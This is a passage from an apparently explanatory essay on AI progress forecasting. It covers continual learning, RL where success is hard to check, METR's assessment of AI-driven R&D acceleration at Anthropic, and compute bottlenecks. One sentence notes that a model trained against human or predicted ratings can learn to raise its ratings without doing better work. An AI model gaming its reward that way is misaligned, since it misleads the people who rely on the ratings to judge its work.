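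One of Alexander's readers thinks the obstacle to models learning on the job is mainly economic. If a company's copy of a model learned this way, the company would have to start again whenever the developer released a better one, which now happens every few months. Developers may therefore see little reason to work on such learning while ordinary training still brings quick gains. Another reader objects that the learning must also be fast to be useful. A worker who needs 5 to 10 demonstrations is easy to train, but a model that learned 100 times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000.

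This limit matters most for jobs that depend on local knowledge, including much of the office work that Patel describes. It matters less in mathematics, where the problem statement and published results often contain everything the model needs. A model with fixed weights has already helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the limit does not stop all progress.

### Goals that a computer can't check

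RL works best where a program can tell good work from bad. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a new research direction has both problems.

METR included some tasks of this kind in its November tests. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the same models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. These results, together with Epoch AI's, are the best evidence that the extra progress from RL has been concentrated in fields where work can be checked automatically.

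But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. The number of useful designs can stay at zero for a long time while the designs get better, then rise quickly once some are good enough. Developers can also replace an automatic check with human ratings, or with a model that predicts those ratings. That costs more, and the model being trained can learn to get higher ratings without doing better work.

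Past doubts about reasoning models have also turned out to look mistaken, so a present weakness may not be permanent. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how a team at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions. Not long afterwards, reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But olympiad answers are easier to check than the value of a research plan, so the reversal in mathematics is only weak evidence about judgement.

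A lack of automatic checks would therefore slow progress on some skills but not others. Research judgement is one of the affected skills, and it is especially important for forecasting because developers need it to find the next addition to the recipe.

### Could a new method arrive quickly?

If one of these limits is real and the present recipe can't overcome it, progress would depend on how long researchers take to find something better. Alexander's essay, "New Paradigms Won't Save You", argues that this need not take long. As readers summarise it, AI companies are content to scale what they have while it works. If scaling stopped working, they would all set their researchers to finding a new method at about the same time.

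The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed an older version of this idea. As Fisher and Severini explain, he accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but believes that a series of successors keeps overall growth going. The recent history of language models looks a little like this, since RL on reasoning brought progress while OpenAI's pretraining stood still. But a forecaster can't count on a successor. After Minsky and Papert showed the limits of the perceptron, researchers took well over a decade to develop a practical way to train networks with several layers.

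Today's researchers have far more money, more computing power and help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of that help. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues had not expected this. They now all think that in 2027 AI will probably be good enough for a company to prefer it to its entire staff of human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down.

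Outsiders can't check the most important part of that assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. nostalgebraist has a much less dramatic explanation for the same speed-up, which is that RL on reasoning reached Anthropic late. If that's right, AI may have contributed less than METR thinks, and the speed-up would be weaker evidence that a new method could arrive quickly. METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist could not, so its estimate deserves some weight, but the disagreement will be hard to settle while that evidence stays private.

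Computing could slow the search even if AI provides plenty of labour, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. The pace of research is then proportional to

√(L × C),

where L is the amount of labour and C is the computing available for experiments. Cotra estimates that a doubling of overall progress requires algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. If C stays the same, L has to grow by a factor of four to nine. Each further doubling in the pace of algorithm research would take four times as much labour again, and more than that if good ideas become harder to find.

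In a harsher model, researchers need labour and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra labour achieves nothing once computing runs short. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling at Anthropic already rules out the strongest views of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise reports that METR has found no bottlenecks so far. But Davidson still considers it plausible that computing will become a bottleneck later. Some new methods may also work only at a scale nobody has tried, and researchers could not find those without larger training runs.

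A shortage of computing power would affect fields as different as law and protein design at the same time. Developers need computing power to pretrain larger models, run RL, operate teams of agents and look for a new recipe if the present one stops working.
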